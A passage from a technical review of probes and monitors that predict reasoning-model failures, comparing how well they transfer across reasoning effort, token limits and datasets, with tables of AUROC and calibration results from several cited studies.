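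*LLMs Encode Their Failures* trained probes on gpt-oss-20b's internal activations from before the model began to write, to predict whether a majority vote over five attempts would be wrong. AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. Extra reasoning may let the model solve the questions whose difficulty is easiest to detect in advance, leaving failures that are harder to predict. These figures measure how predictable failures are at each effort level, not how a probe trained on low-effort labels would perform after a switch to high effort, though they give reason to expect it to do worse.

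Zhang and colleagues report results at several token limits in *Stop Before You Fail*, but they must have used the same failure labels for all of them. Their monitors make a model give up early on questions it is likely to fail. The monitors' reported accuracy and the share of failures they catch are the same at limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens as at each model's maximum, which is between 32,000 and 128,000. Without a monitor, the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model averaged 2,040 tokens per attempt under the lowest limit and 4,030 under the next, so the limits must have cut off nearly all attempts. Its reported accuracy is nevertheless 76.9% in both cases. That figure almost certainly comes from the full-length runs, with the shorter limits applied only to the token counts. The results show how many tokens the monitors save at each limit, but not whether they would predict the failures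 that a 2,048-token limit causes.

Someone with stored long traces could test transfer directly with little extra compute. They would compute new labels at several shorter cutoffs, train a monitor on each set, and tabulate how each monitor does on every other set. If the monitors read only the question, the model wouldn't have to generate any new text.

### Transfer to other datasets

Researchers have tested monitors on new datasets more often than on new evaluation setups. A new dataset changes the questions but not how they are labelled, so a monitor can pass the test while still depending on one grader or token limit.

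*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes from a different group than *Stop Before You Fail*. It uses small classifiers that read a model's hidden states each time the model states a possible answer in its trace, and predict whether that answer is right. The same Gemini model extracted and judged the answers in every dataset. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled Llama model. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability that an answer is right and how often such answers are right.

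| Training data | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, but the probe trained on GSM8K was only a little better than chance on logic questions. The probe trained on logic questions ranked AIME answers as well as one trained on AIME itself (AUROC 0.81 against 0.80), but its calibration error was three times as large (0.31 against 0.10). A monitor's old threshold may therefore not work on new data, even if its AUROC there is good.

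Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested whether probes transfer among 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, language and other areas. They copied a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer directly, and their labels record whether that answer was correct. They trained each probe to predict these labels on one task, then tested it on the others.

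| Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

For each model, the probes beat chance on 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks, so they transfer at least partly in almost every case, but an AUROC of 0.65 is too low for most practical uses. Neither model is a dedicated reasoning model, and the probes don't predict the model's own failures, so the results are only a rough guide to how failure monitors would transfer.

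*Stop Before You Fail* reports much better transfer. Its classifiers, trained on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, caught between 90.5% and 100% of four models' failures on GSM8K and AIME. But the paper doesn't report how many solved questions the classifiers flagged in this test. Models fail most of Humanity's Last Exam, so a classifier trained on it might flag a large share of other questions too. In the paper's main experiment, on competition mathematics, the classifiers flagged at most 4% of the questions that the models had solved. The same figure for GSM8K would show whether the classifiers flag too many solved questions after transfer. Models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so even a modest rate of false alarms would affect many correct answers.

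Even a monitor that never trains on failure labels may need adjusting for new questions. When Ettifouri and colleagues moved their program from MATH-500 to Omni-MATH, they had to raise its alarm threshold from 11.4 to 47.7 to keep false alarms on healthy development traces just under 5%. With the new threshold, the program intervened on 4.6% of attempts instead of 22.6%. It had raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MATH-500 but did not raise it on Omni-MATH.
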